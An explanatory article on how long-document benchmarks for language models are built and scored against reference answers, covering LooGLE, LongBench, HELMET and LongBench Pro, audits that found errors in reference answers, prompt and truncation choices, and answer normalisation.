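# Scoring long-document benchmarks for language models against reference answers

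## What a long-document benchmark with reference answers consists of

A long-document benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each task comes with a long text, such as a scientific paper, a company's annual report, a film script or a novel. The benchmark also includes a correct answer to each task, called the reference answer. To test a model, an evaluator gives it the text and the task, compares its output with the reference answer and records a score. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare models or to check whether a new training method helps.

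*LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) represents each item as an input I, a context C and an answer A. In a question-answering task, I is the question, C is the document and A is the reference answer. I and A are usually short, while C can run to thousands of words. A working test also needs an instruction stating the task and the form of the reply. The text the model returns is the output. A scoring rule turns the output and the reference answer into a number, and the numbers for many items are averaged into one score.

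That last step can combine quite different measures. *ZeroSCROLLS* (Shaham, Ivgi and colleagues, 2023) averaged scores over ten tasks, and the GPT-4 model of early 2023 scored 41.7 out of 100. That average includes 89.2% accuracy on multiple-choice questions about stories and articles, and 17.3 points on summaries of television episodes, where the scoring rule counted shared words.

### Tokens and context windows

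Models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most benchmarks state their lengths in tokens. The Wikipedia articles in *LooGLE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) average 17,604 words, or 21,017 tokens, which is about 1.2 tokens per word.

The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. It must fit the instruction and the question as well as the document. The general-purpose models that Shaham and colleagues tested in 2023 had windows of 4,096 to 8,192 tokens. In 2026, commercial models commonly offer windows of a million tokens. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5* lists one for that model. *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google equates a million tokens with up to 1,500 pages of text, and that users complained Google's chat service did not support a window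 that large.

Old results need to be read with the model's context window in mind. LooGLE documents average more than 24,000 tokens, so testers had to cut about two-thirds of a typical document to fit it into an 8,000-token window. The same document fills less than 3% of a million-token window.

### One question from document to score

LooGLE is a convenient example because Li and colleagues printed their prompts and sample items in full. They posted a first version, *LooGLE*, in November 2023 and published the benchmark at the ACL conference in 2024. The benchmark contains 776 scientific papers, Wikipedia articles, and film and television scripts, all from 2022 or later.

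One of the documents is the Wikipedia article on José Luis Picardo, a Spanish architect. It is 11,166 words long. One question on it reads: "Who did Picardo collaborate with for building preservation and restoration projects?" The evidence is a single sentence. It relates that Picardo, after qualifying in 1951, worked on a number of such projects with Fernando Chueca Goitia, an architect and architectural historian eight years his senior. The stored reference answer is: "He collaborated with Spanish architect and architectural historian Fernando Chueca Goitia." (A language model drafted questions of this kind from segments of the articles, and people then reviewed them.)

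To run the item, the tester sends the model a single prompt. It starts with an instruction to answer from the text below, followed by the article and the question, and ends with the word "Answer:". The tester does not give the model the reference answer or any hint about where the evidence sentence is.

If the output is "Fernando Chueca Goitia", anyone who knows the article would call it right. One of the scoring rules that Li and colleagues used approximates that judgment. They gave GPT-4 the question, the reference answer and the output, and told it to reply only True or False according to whether the two answers mean the same. Under this rule, the score on this type of question is the share of outputs that receive True.

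A rule that counts shared words can score a wrong output above a correct one. The correct output contains only three of the reference answer's eleven words. If another model copied the reference sentence but ended it with Javier Carvajal Ferrer, a different architect whom the article also mentions, its output would be wrong but would share eight of the eleven words.

The question about Chueca Goitia is a short-dependency question, meaning that one sentence or passage of the document answers it. A long-dependency question needs evidence from several distant parts of the document, and LooGLE has some about the same article. In one, the model must name architectural projects that Picardo worked on, and the reference answer lists three: the state hotel chain Paradores, a headquarters for the Juan March foundation, and a riding arena. The first piece of evidence is about 1,500 words into the article,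 the second nearly 8,000 words later, and the third some 650 words after that. In another, the model must put four of Picardo's castle and building restorations in chronological order. The reference answer is just "1, 3, 2, 4", but the article does not present the events in that order, so the model has to find a date for each.

### Task types and ways of comparing

LooGLE's 6,448 items fall into four types, and most other long-document benchmarks use some of the same ones.

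- Short-dependency questions (1,951 items) test whether a model can find one fact in a long text.
- Long-dependency questions (1,101 items) test whether it can gather evidence from distant places and then combine it, put it in order or calculate with it.
- Summaries (516 items) test whether it can pick out the main content of a whole document and restate it. The documents are scientific papers, and each paper's own abstract is the reference answer.
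- Cloze questions (2,880 items) give the model a short account of part of a script with names masked out, which it must restore. They test whether it can keep track of people, places and organisations.

There are also three main ways of comparing an output with its reference answer.

- Word overlap counts the words, or sequences of words, that the two texts share. The strictest version, exact match, gives a point only if they are the same.
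- Embedding similarity compares the vectors (lists of numbers) by which a neural language model represents the words of each text, so that a paraphrase can also score well.
- A judge model is a language model that receives both texts and decides whether, or how well, the output agrees with the reference answer.

Li and colleagues applied all three to the same answers, and which model ranked higher depended on the measure. On short-dependency questions, the judge model gave 71.5 to the version of GPT-4 with a 32,000-token window and 54.0 to the version with an 8,000-token window. The 8,000-token version scored higher on ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, by 65.8 to 60.8. It also scored higher on BERTScore, an embedding measure, by 87.9 to 78.7. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger-window version's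 longer answers, which the automatic measures penalise. Both models date from 2023, so the scores are out of date as a record of what models can do, but they are still useful for showing how the measures behave.

### How the benchmarks developed

The direct forerunner of these benchmarks is *SCROLLS* (2022), a collection of existing datasets with naturally long texts in one common format. Its users trained a separate model for each task. After general-purpose chatbots arrived, Shaham and colleagues took six of its tasks, added four and left out the training data, so that a model had to work from the instruction alone. Two more collections, *L-Eval* (An, Gong and colleagues, 2023) and LongBench, followed within three months. LooGLE, released in November 2023, has longer documents and far more hand-written questions that require evidence from distant parts of the text.

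By late 2024 these texts were short for the newest models, so *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses tasks whose length a tester can set, up to 128,000 tokens. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) goes up to about two million words, and *LooGLE v2* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) up to about two million tokens. The most recent, *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), stops at 256,000 tokens but covers 25 kinds of task in English and Chinese.

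| Benchmark | Authors | First posted | Length of text | Tasks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroSCROLLS | Shaham and colleagues | May 2023 | Task averages from 1,749 to 49,384 words | Questions, summaries, aggregation | Word overlap; accuracy on multiple choice; special measures for two tasks |
| L-Eval | An and colleagues | July 2023 | 3,000 to 200,000 tokens | Exam-style questions, open questions, summaries | Accuracy; word overlap; judge model |
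| LongBench | Bai and colleagues | August 2023 | Average 6,711 words (English) | Questions, summaries, learning from examples, synthetic tasks, code | Mostly word overlap; accuracy |
| LooGLE | Li and colleagues | November 2023 | Average 19,367 words | Short- and long-dependency questions, summaries, cloze | Word overlap; embedding similarity; judge model |
| HELMET | Yen and colleagues | October 2024 | Up to 128,000 tokens | Seven categories, including questions, summaries and citation | Word overlap; accuracy; judge model for summaries and some questions |
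| LongBench v2 | Bai and colleagues | December 2024 | 8,000 to 2 million words | 503 questions in six categories | Multiple choice only |
| LooGLE v2 | He and colleagues | October 2025 | 16,000 to 2 million tokens | 1,934 questions on law, finance, games and code | Mostly multiple choice; some numbers and file lists |
| LongBench Pro | Chen and colleagues | January 2026 | 8,000 to 256,000 tokens | 1,500 items in 25 sub-tasks | Multiple choice for questions; overlap measures for lists; word overlap and semantic similarity for summaries |

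Context lengths have continued to grow. *UNREAL* (2026) describes a question-answering test with contexts from 8,000 to 100 million tokens. The evidence for each question stays at the same relative position as the irrelevant text around it grows.

The last column of the table shows a second change, away from free-form answers. An and colleagues had already given seven of their twenty sub-tasks fixed-form answers, because they thought open-ended tasks raised problems of fairness. In LongBench v2, Bai and colleagues made every item a question with four options, because they considered word-overlap scores unreliable, and judge models expensive and possibly biased. LooGLE v2, by He and colleagues, also restricts the form of answers, "for a robust evaluation". It counts a numerical answer as correct if it lies within 5% of the true value, and most of its other questions are multiple choice. Its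 comparison of benchmarks marks the first LooGLE, which two of the same researchers worked on, as lacking robust evaluation.

Yen and colleagues also distrusted word overlap, citing evidence that it agrees poorly with human judgement on long outputs, but they kept the summaries and some of the free-form questions and had a judge model compare the responses with the reference answers. Chen and colleagues made their question-answering tasks multiple choice but kept summaries, with three reference summaries for each document. Multiple-choice questions and judge models both remain in use in 2026. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026), a paper on a new model, reports results on LongBench v2. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) uses a judge model to compare short answers about long documents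 with their references.

Multiple choice removes most of the doubt about whether an output agrees with the reference answer, but a model that guesses at random among four options is right a quarter of the time. He and colleagues found that some openly available models failed to work out a financial figure from a report, yet scored points on comparing companies, mainly by guessing among a few options. A multiple-choice test also cannot show whether a model can write a good summary, which is a large part of what people want from it.

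Whatever the format, the score depends only on the final answer. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) criticises current long-document benchmarks for offering little assessment of how a model selects and organises evidence before it answers. In the Picardo example, a model could produce the right name because it found the evidence sentence among 11,166 words, or because it had seen the article during training, since Wikipedia is public. A model can also lose points for a correct answer. Shaham and colleagues found that GPT-4 often gave correct answers in the wrong form, such as a full sentence where the instruction asked for a phrase, which lowers a word-overlap score. Two models' scores can therefore differ for reasons that have little to do with how well they understood the document.

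## Choosing documents, writing questions and fixing the reference answers

*Can Long-Context Language Models Understand Long Contexts?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the LooGLE team chose documents. The team kept only texts of more than 10,000 words, and wanted ones published too recently for most models of the time to have seen them in training. They drew scientific papers at random from 10,000 entries posted between January 2022 and April 2023 on arXiv, a public archive of research papers. They took encyclopedia articles from a download of Wikipedia, and film and television scripts from three websites. The team considered books but rejected them because most of the suitable ones were under licence.

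| Source | Documents | Average words | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 516 | 16,988 | 516 summaries |
| Wikipedia articles | 105 | 17,604 | 1,951 short-dependency and 459 long-dependency questions |
| Film and TV scripts | 155 | 28,483 | 2,880 cloze questions and 642 long-dependency questions |

Each kind of document has its own tasks. All the short-dependency questions are about Wikipedia articles, while 58% of the long-dependency questions are about scripts, which are about 60% longer on average and tell much of their story in dialogue. If a model does worse on long-dependency questions, part of the drop may come from the difference in documents.

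The reference summaries were existing abstracts, so nobody had to write them. The cloze questions came from a model's summaries of parts of the scripts. The questions about facts took more work, and Li and colleagues wrote the short and long ones in quite different ways.

### Short questions drafted by a model

GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, wrote the short-dependency questions. Li and colleagues cut each Wikipedia article into segments and gave the model one segment at a time. In the prompt, which is printed in *LooGLE*, they asked for two questions with answers "in as few words as possible", plus the text that supports each answer. People then reviewed the question-answer pairs and cut inessential context and repetition from some of the answers. This produced about 19 questions per article.

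The evidence for these questions is always in one place, because the model saw only one segment. Their wording also tends to follow the source. One question is "What was the nickname given to the 18th century period?", and the evidence sentence begins with the statement that the 18th century "was nicknamed" the Age of Enlightenment. A search for the question's words would find that sentence.

The 2023 test results fit this. One system used LlamaIndex, a tool that finds passages resembling the question and gives only those to a model. The judge model marked 59.6% of this system's answers to short-dependency questions correct, compared with 54.0% for the 8,000-token version of GPT-4. On long-dependency questions, the system scored 37.6% and GPT-4 scored 42.1%.

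Drafting from a single segment can also produce a reference answer that is not the only correct one, because the drafting model had not seen the rest of the article. If a later part of the Picardo article named another collaborator on restoration work besides Chueca Goitia, a model that had read the whole article might give that name and be marked wrong. A human reviewer would catch this only by reading the whole article with the question in mind. Li and colleagues describe edits to the answers, but no check of this kind.

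### Long questions written by people

For the long-dependency questions, Li and colleagues recruited students from leading universities and barred them from using ChatGPT or similar tools. The students worked on 140 documents, drawn at random from the Wikipedia articles and scripts, in three steps:

1. A questioner read the document, wrote five to ten questions, answered them and marked the passages that supported each answer.
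2. An answerer, who received the document and the questions but not the answers, read the whole text, answered every question and reported any that broke the rules or had no definite answer.
3. The questioner revised the questions in light of those reports and merged the two sets of answers into the final reference answers.

The rules in *LooGLE* recommended at least 5,000 words between the first and last piece of evidence, allowed no more than four questions of one type per document, and required answers to be "deterministic and objective". Reading one document took three to five hours, and *LooGLE* puts the total work at no less than 1,260 hours. In the finished set, about 37% of the questions require inference, 35% require gathering several facts, 20% require putting events in order and 9% require a calculation.

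The 5,000-word rule sets how far apart the evidence must be, so two numbers at opposite ends of an article can satisfy it. One calculation question asks how much the population of Barcelona grew from the end of the 19th century to 1970. The article gives 400,000 for the end of the century and, more than 7,000 words later, 1,745,142 for 1970. The reference answer is 1,345,142. This is far more precise than the article supports, because the first figure is obviously rounded, and "about 1.35 million" would arguably be better.

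Keeping answers deterministic was also hard. The question about Picardo's architectural projects asks for "some" of them, and the article describes more than the three in the reference answer. A model could correctly name others, such as the castle conversions in the timeline question, and still not match the reference. The answer to the timeline question is also open to dispute. For the castle at Sigüenza, the evidence printed with the question gives 1964 as the year Picardo was looking at possible hotel sites. If the conversion began after 1965, the reference order of "1, 3, 2, 4" is wrong.

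The questioners drafted 1,137 pairs, and the answerers objected to 206 of them. After revision, 1,101 remained. Li and colleagues report an inter-annotator agreement of 81.88%.

The agreement rate looks like the share of pairs to which the answerer raised no objection, before any revision. Subtracting 206 from 1,137 leaves 931, which is 81.88% of 1,137. The rate therefore probably doesn't measure how often two careful readers gave the same answer. If it did, it would suggest a rough ceiling of about 82% for models, because a model could hardly be expected to match the first reader's answers more often than a second person who read the whole document with care.

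On that reading, the ceiling for the finished benchmark is probably higher than 82%, but we cannot tell from that figure how much higher. If the 36 pairs that disappeared were all among the 206, then 170 of the final 1,101 had needed revision and 931 had not. If those 931 are sound, a perfect reader would score at least 84.6%, and 100% if every revision worked. The ceiling could be below 84.6% if the answerers missed faults, and the Barcelona and Picardo examples suggest they missed some. A fresh reader answering the revised questions blind would have given a direct estimate, but Li and colleagues report no such test.

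### Models draft, people check

Writing questions by hand becomes very slow when texts reach 256,000 tokens. For LongBench Pro, Chen and colleagues had people check questions drafted by five leading models of 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. Each draft contained a question, a reference answer, an explanation of how the question fitted the task, and a worked solution citing the evidence. An annotator checked the draft against the document and repaired or discarded it if it was faulty. The annotator then put the question to all five models, and normally dropped it as too easy if they all got it right. An expert reviewed the remaining questions.

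Chen and colleagues had the reference answers checked for correctness in a second round. Many of these answers are lists, such as all the articles on which two documents conflict, and a list can be wrong because something is missing. In their experience, people reliably judge whether a given entry belongs on a list, but models are better at producing possible entries. They therefore collected answers to each question from five models. Two annotators independently checked every entry in the reference answer, then searched the models' answers for correct entries missing from the reference. If either annotator saw a problem, an expert decided.

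To test the approach, Chen and colleagues had people alone, models alone and the two combined build items from 50 documents, and three experts rated the items from 0 to 1 on five criteria. Items made by people alone did worst on answer correctness, because their answers left things out. Items made by models alone sometimes contained invented facts. The combined method had the best average, 0.961, against 0.948 for people alone and 0.896 for models alone. The difference between the first two is small for 50 documents. One of the five criteria was also difficulty, measured by how many of the five models failed, and the combined method selects questions by that same measure. The omissions are still relevant to LooGLE, because people alone wrote its long-dependency answers, although the questioner could also draw on a second reader's answers.

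Some benchmarks also leave the checking to models. *SagaScale* (2026), which uses novels typically longer than 100,000 tokens, has the model DeepSeek-R1 write the question-answer pairs and keeps only those whose answers pass a verification step. The argument is that checking a supplied answer is simpler than finding one. This is convincing when the answer is a single fact stated in one sentence, but the checker still has to go through the whole text to tell whether a list is missing anything.

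Chen and colleagues audited 300 of their 1,500 items, spread evenly over tasks, languages and lengths. They found 97.3% of the reference answers fully correct and described the faults in the other eight or so as minor. With a sample of this size, the share of fully correct answers in the whole benchmark could plausibly be anywhere from 95% to 99%. They estimate that the faulty answers affected the overall score by 0.96 points, which is small but larger than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.81-point lead over GPT-5 at the top of their ranking.

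### Errors that later audits found

Since 2025 several groups have rechecked the reference answers in datasets of long texts. *LiteraryQA* (Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli, 2025) reworks part of NarrativeQA, a set of questions about whole books and film scripts. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) corrects a benchmark of questions about PDF files that average 47.5 pages. Penfield Labs audited LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, in a company blog post, *We audited LoCoMo* (2026). *VL-DocIR* (2026) instead tests whether a system can find the right pages, so its references are sets of pages, and people audited a sample of them.

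| Dataset | Auditor | What the auditor examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | Bonomo and colleagues | 4,223 test questions on 138 books | 1,608 changed (38%) |
| MMLongBench-Doc | Zhang | Mainly questions that one system answered confidently and lost | 106 of 1,082 items corrected (9.8%) |
| LoCoMo | Penfield Labs | 1,540 questions | 99 reference answers wrong (6.4%) |
| VL-DocIR | *VL-DocIR* | Sample of 800 entries | 54 faulty (6.75%) |
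| LongBench Pro | Chen and colleagues | Sample of 300 items | About 8 faulty (2.7%) |

These rates measure different things. The 38% for NarrativeQA is a rate of edits, many of which only rephrased text that was already acceptable. Bonomo and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, find and correct faulty questions and answers. Two people checked a sample and approved about 95% of the changes to only the question or only the answer, but 65% of the changes to both. Bonomo and colleagues therefore discarded the 308 pairs in which the model had changed both.

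They also found a more serious fault in NarrativeQA, whose question writers had worked from summaries. For 8 of the 177 books in the test set, the summary did not belong to the book, so the 320 questions on those books could not be answered from the text. LongBench, L-Eval and HELMET all include NarrativeQA, so they may contain some of the same errors.

In 26 of the 106 cases Zhang corrected, the reference answer contradicts the document. One lacks a minus sign. It puts the change in Amazon's allowance for returned goods at 60.3%, although the allowance had dropped, from 156 to 62. In another 16 the reference answer is incomplete, and in 14 it states that the document does not answer the question when it does. Ten questions are about a document that is missing from the dataset because a different PDF has its file name. Another 19 questions are ambiguous, such as one asking for a company's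 "total debt" when the accounts list loans and lease liabilities separately. Zhang first reworded this to "all debt plus all lease liabilities", which made clear that leases count but made it unclear whether to include a loan disclosed only in a note. The final version names the balance sheet lines to add up.

In LoCoMo, one reference answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB. Penfield Labs found that the conversation refers to the car only as "this beauty", with a caption mentioning a red sports car. The model appears only in a search phrase that the dataset's makers used to find the picture. Another 24 reference answers attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. These findings come from a company blog, which is not the strongest source, but Penfield Labs published all 99 errors for others to check. Researchers testing memory systems have also found errors, and *LazyMem* (2026) reports 19 LoCoMo questions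 whose reference answers have the wrong subject, the wrong date or an unsupported claim about time.

Other complaints about LoCoMo are harder to settle. Questions about what "might" be true invite disputes, and *Mnemosyne* (2025) objects to one of them, "What might John's degree be in?" The reference answer is political science, public administration or public affairs. The system under test answered mechanical engineering and was marked wrong, although its developers thought the conversations clearly supported that answer.

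The VL-DocIR audit suggests errors are more common when the evidence is spread out. Reviewers found faults in 11.5% of the entries whose evidence came from more than one document and in about 5% of the rest. If question answering follows the same pattern, reference answers will be faulty more often for long-dependency questions than for short-dependency ones.

### What errors do to scores

Suppose that a share *e* of the reference answers is wrong, and that the errors are spread evenly over easy and hard questions. A model that truly answers a share *a* of the questions correctly will then get

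score = *a*(1 − *e*) + *m* · *e*

where *m* is the share of wrong reference answers that the model's output happens to match. A perfect reader has *a* = 1 and *m* = 0 and scores 1 − *e*. On LoCoMo that is 93.6%, the maximum that Penfield Labs give.

These errors matter more for better models. With 6.4% of reference answers wrong and *m* = 0, a model that scores 60% has lost about 4 of its 40 missing points to errors in the reference answers, and a model that scores 90% has lost about 6 of its 10. The effect may be stronger in practice, because errors are probably not spread evenly. Zhang points out that a weak system gets a hard question wrong anyway, so a faulty reference answer does not lower its score. From the scores alone, a reader cannot tell whether strong models have stopped improving or have reached the limit set by the reference answers.

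Corrections can introduce a bias too. Zhang found most of the errors by checking questions where one system's confident answer had been marked wrong, so the corrections tend to raise that system's score. This method would miss wrong reference answers that the system agreed with. Zhang acknowledges that the sample was biased and that the error rate for the whole benchmark is unknown.

### Whether drafting favours the models that drafted

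A model that wrote a wrong reference answer may well make the same mistake when it takes the test, which raises its *m*. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much models gain from this and related effects. They had seven models write tests in mathematics and language understanding, then had every model take every test. Because tests differ in difficulty, they divided each model's score on a test by the average score of all seven models on that test. They then compared each model's relative score on its own test with its relative score on a test written by people.

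On average, models did better on their own tests by 0.103 of the average score in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, or about 6 and 3.5 points on a test with an average score of 60. To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues varied one thing at a time. For example, they kept the human-written questions but used a model's own answers as the reference answers. Wrong reference answers accounted for 67% of the advantage in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The rest came from the choice of topics and, to a slightly smaller degree, the style of the questions.

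Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found a bias strong enough that each model ranked itself first. They worked mainly on machine translation, where the models wrote the source texts and graded the translations. The bias should be weaker in a long-document benchmark, where people wrote the documents, but neither study tested one.

If wrong reference answers are the main cause of the drafting models' advantage, human checking should remove most of it. The audit of LongBench Pro found 2.7% of reference answers faulty, so a model could gain at most 2.7 points by matching all of them, and each of the five drafting models wrote only some. The models could still have an advantage from topics and style. The rule for selecting questions works against them, since Chen and colleagues kept mainly questions that at least one of the five had failed.

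Of the 46 models tested, the five that drafted questions ranked first, second, third, fourth and sixth. This does not settle whether drafting gave them an advantage, because Chen and colleagues had chosen them for being among the best models available. A direct test would compare how each of the five scored on its own questions and on those drafted by the other four, but Chen and colleagues do not report this comparison.

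LooGLE raises the same question, because GPT-3.5 drafted the short-dependency questions and was then tested on them. According to the judge model, the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5 beat the 8,000-token version of GPT-4 by 12.8 points on those questions, but by only 2.9 points on the long-dependency questions, which people wrote. Either an advantage for the drafting model or the larger context window would produce this pattern. A short-dependency question depends on a single passage, which GPT-3.5 was more likely to receive because it was given twice as much of each document.

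## Running the model and preparing its output for scoring

Before testers compare an output with a reference answer, they make several choices, including how much of the document to give the model. Some of these choices change scores by more than the usual gap between two good models.

### Cutting documents that do not fit

When a document is too long for the model, LooGLE keeps the beginning and the end and joins them. LongBench Pro does the same, though it describes this as cutting from the middle. HELMET and L-Eval cut from the end, so the model gets only the opening of the document.

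The evidence for LooGLE's question about Picardo's architectural projects is in three places, about 1,500, 9,400 and 10,100 words into an 11,166-word article. An 8,000-token window, with 500 tokens set aside for the instruction, question and answer, holds about 6,250 of those words. If the tester cuts the middle of the article and keeps equal parts from the start and end, all three pieces survive, because the second part starts at about word 8,000. If the tester cuts from the end, the model receives only the first piece and cannot give the full answer, however capable it is. Cutting the middle would instead lose evidence 5,000 words in, which cutting from the end would keep.

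Yen and colleagues cut every document to the same set of lengths, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They count length with one model's tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), so every model gets the same text. Chen and colleagues cut only when a document exceeds the window of the model under test. A model with a 128,000-token window therefore gets less than half of a 256,000-token document, while a model with a million-token window gets all of it. Their score reflects the size of the window as well as the quality of the reading. That is reasonable for choosing a model to use, but less so for finding out which model reads better. (Varying the cut on purpose can also show whether a task needs the whole document.)

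Testers also need to shorten the document before they assemble the prompt. In LooGLE the question comes after the article, so cutting the finished prompt from the end would remove the question.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Yen and colleagues put two worked examples in most of their prompts to show the model the form of reply they want. For long-document questions and summaries, they replace each example's document with a short placeholder phrase, which saves tokens. They measured the effect on five tasks at 128,000 tokens and averaged three runs with different random seeds. The table gives the results for questions about novels from ∞Bench, an earlier collection of tasks on very long texts. The score counts the words a reply shares with the reference answer, which is usually a name.

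| Model | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 49.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 29.8 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.8 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.4 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29.1 | 37.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base version | 36.1 | 36.6 |

Without examples, the August version of GPT-4o scores 19 points below the May version and also below a small base model, one trained only to continue text. With examples, it scores less than 3 points below the May version and 12 points above the base model. The two examples came without their documents, so the August version probably learned from them to reply with a bare name rather than to understand novels better. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation, because wordiness lowers scores much less there. On multiple-choice questions about novels, the August version went from 75.3 to 72.7 and GPT-4o-mini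 from 72.0 to 69.3, changes about as large as the variation between runs.

Including examples in the prompt can also lower scores. On a test of looking up values in a long list of random keys, the May version of GPT-4o scored 99.3 without examples and 36.7 with them.

### Telling the model how long its answer should be

An and colleagues address wordy replies more directly by counting the words in the reference answer and stating that number in the instruction, for example "We need a 50-word summary". They call this length-instruction-enhanced evaluation.

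The length instruction can change scores greatly. On questions that people had typed into Google, Claude-100k, a 2023 Anthropic model, wrote answers that were on average 135 words longer than the references. Its token F1, which combines the share of output words found in the reference with the share of reference words found in the output, was 9.84. With the instruction, its answers averaged one word longer than the references, and its score rose to 57.76. ChatGLM2-6B-32k, a small open model whose answers were already short, rose only from 31.45 to 37.94. Claude therefore went from trailing the small model by more than 20 points to leading it by almost 20. GPT-4, as judge, preferred Claude's answers both with and without the instruction.

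To find out which ranking people agree with, An and colleagues had seven models answer 85 open-ended questions, once with the length instruction and once without. Three doctoral students who worked on long-context models rated every answer from 1 to 5. An and colleagues then compared each automatic measure's ranking of the models with the ranking by average human rating, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

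Seven models form 21 pairs. A τ of 1 means that the measure and the raters order every pair alike, and 0 means that they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. The average scores that An and colleagues print give these values:

| Measure | τ without length instruction | τ with length instruction | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 5, then 2 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.71 | 0.81 | 3, then 2 |
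| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.81 | 0.90 | 2, then 1 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.95 (one tie) | 1.00 | 0, then 0 |

The paper's text gives the rise for ROUGE-L as 0.5 to 0.8, which fits the token F1 scores better. The whole improvement for ROUGE-L comes from one pair of models. The instruction clearly helps token F1, but seven models are too few to say much about the other measures. The first version of the paper also stated that every measure except GPT-4 failed to correlate with human judgement, but values of 0.71 and 0.81 do not support that. In their 2024 ACL abstract, An and colleagues make the milder claim that the instruction and judge models "can better correlate with human judgments".

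The instruction also raised the human ratings of all seven models, with Claude-100k going from 3.08 to 4.04. So it both corrects a fault in the measure and produces answers that people like better. A score obtained with the instruction reflects the model's performance with that help.

Telling the model the reference answer's length gives it information that a real user would not have. If the answer is a list, its length hints at the number of entries. The length can also depend on arbitrary wording. The reference answer about Picardo's collaborator has eleven words, so a model told to write eleven words would have to pad a three-word name. Yen and colleagues use length instructions only for tasks with long outputs, such as summaries, where the reference's length reveals much less.

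### Output limits and visible reasoning

Testers also limit how many tokens a model may write. The output and the document share the context window, so a higher limit can leave less room for the document. Chen and colleagues allow 1,000 tokens for a direct answer. For an answer with reasoning, they allow 32,000 tokens if the model has a 256,000-token window and 8,000 otherwise. They cut the document to fit the remaining space.

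When a model reasons before it answers, the scoring program has to separate the final answer from the reasoning. Suppose the reasoning includes Javier Carvajal Ferrer as a possible collaborator of Picardo and rules him out, and the final answer is Fernando Chueca Goitia. Substring match, which gives a point if the reference appears anywhere in the output, would accept this output whichever of the two names was the reference. Token F1 would score it very low, because the reasoning adds hundreds of words that the reference lacks.

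Chen and colleagues solve this by instructing the model to write the marker "[Answer]" and then the parts of its answer, one per line. Each question has two prompts, both of which include this instruction. The direct prompt requires the marker first and nothing besides the answer. The reasoning prompt begins its output instructions with "Think step by step" and requires the marker after the reasoning. Chen and colleagues test ordinary models with both prompts, and models trained to reason with only the direct prompt. If a model's trained reasoning can be switched off, they test it with reasoning on and off.

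Scores with and without reasoning are not interchangeable. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 both score 51.7 when they answer directly, but with reasoning the older model scores 56.7 and the newer one 67.8. Some small models score lower with reasoning. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for example, drops from 15.7 to 12.6. If a model runs out of tokens before it writes the marker, there is no answer to score. Missing answers may therefore explain part of such a drop, but an average score can't show how much.

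Both prompts end with a sample output, and the rules for annotators require it to differ from the real answer. This stops a model from scoring by copying the sample, but it also rules out an option. If the sample for a four-option question shows C, then C is wrong. One question in LongBench Pro allows only "support" or "don't support", and its sample shows "support", so a model that had learned the rule could answer correctly without reading the document.

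### Normalisation

Most scoring programs normalise short answers before comparing them, usually by putting everything in lower case, deleting punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and reducing repeated spaces to one. After these steps, "The Age of Enlightenment." matches "Age of Enlightenment", so exact match gives 1 instead of 0.

The same steps cause errors with other kinds of answer:

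- Deleting punctuation turns both "60.3%" and "-60.3%" into "603". The sign error that Zhang corrected in the question about Amazon's returns would be invisible to a program like this.
- The timeline answer "1, 3, 2, 4" becomes "1 3 2 4", but the same answer without spaces becomes "1324", so exact match gives 0.
- "Vitamin A" loses its last letter.
- "José" and "Jose" remain different, because the usual steps leave accents alone.

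Numbers, sequences and names therefore need their own rules. The order of the normalisation steps can also matter, so a description such as "we normalised the answers" is not enough for someone else to reproduce a score.

### Outputs that do not fit the required form

Some outputs contain no answer that the program can score. The model may refuse, repeat itself, run out of tokens or ignore the required format. It may also leave an event out of a timeline or give a cloze answer in invalid JSON (a structured text format).

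Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results in HELMET show how hard it can be to tell such failures from poor comprehension. Its average score on long-document questions was 29.2 at 8,000 tokens, 27.2 at 32,000 and 12.6 at both 64,000 and 128,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 35.5 at 8,000 tokens to 59.6 at 128,000, as the input included more of each book. But Claude still scored 94.7 at 128,000 tokens on simple lookup tasks, where substring match ignores any extra words, so its falling scores on long-document questions may not reflect poor comprehension.

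Yen and colleagues read Claude's outputs and concluded that it scored low mainly because it tended to answer directly and ignore the formatting instructions, leaving out citation markers, rankings and classification labels. It also sometimes refused to answer on copyright grounds or reached the output limit before finishing.

This explains why Claude's scores were generally low, but it does not fully explain why they fell. Most of the cases in the appendix come from citation, ranking and classification tasks, and the appendix does not count failures by length. Claude may have refused more often as the prompt contained more of a novel, or it may have understood less. Lookup is also much easier than answering questions about a plot, so the 94.7 does not rule out a real decline in understanding. Counting refusals, cut-off answers and wrong answers at each length would settle this.

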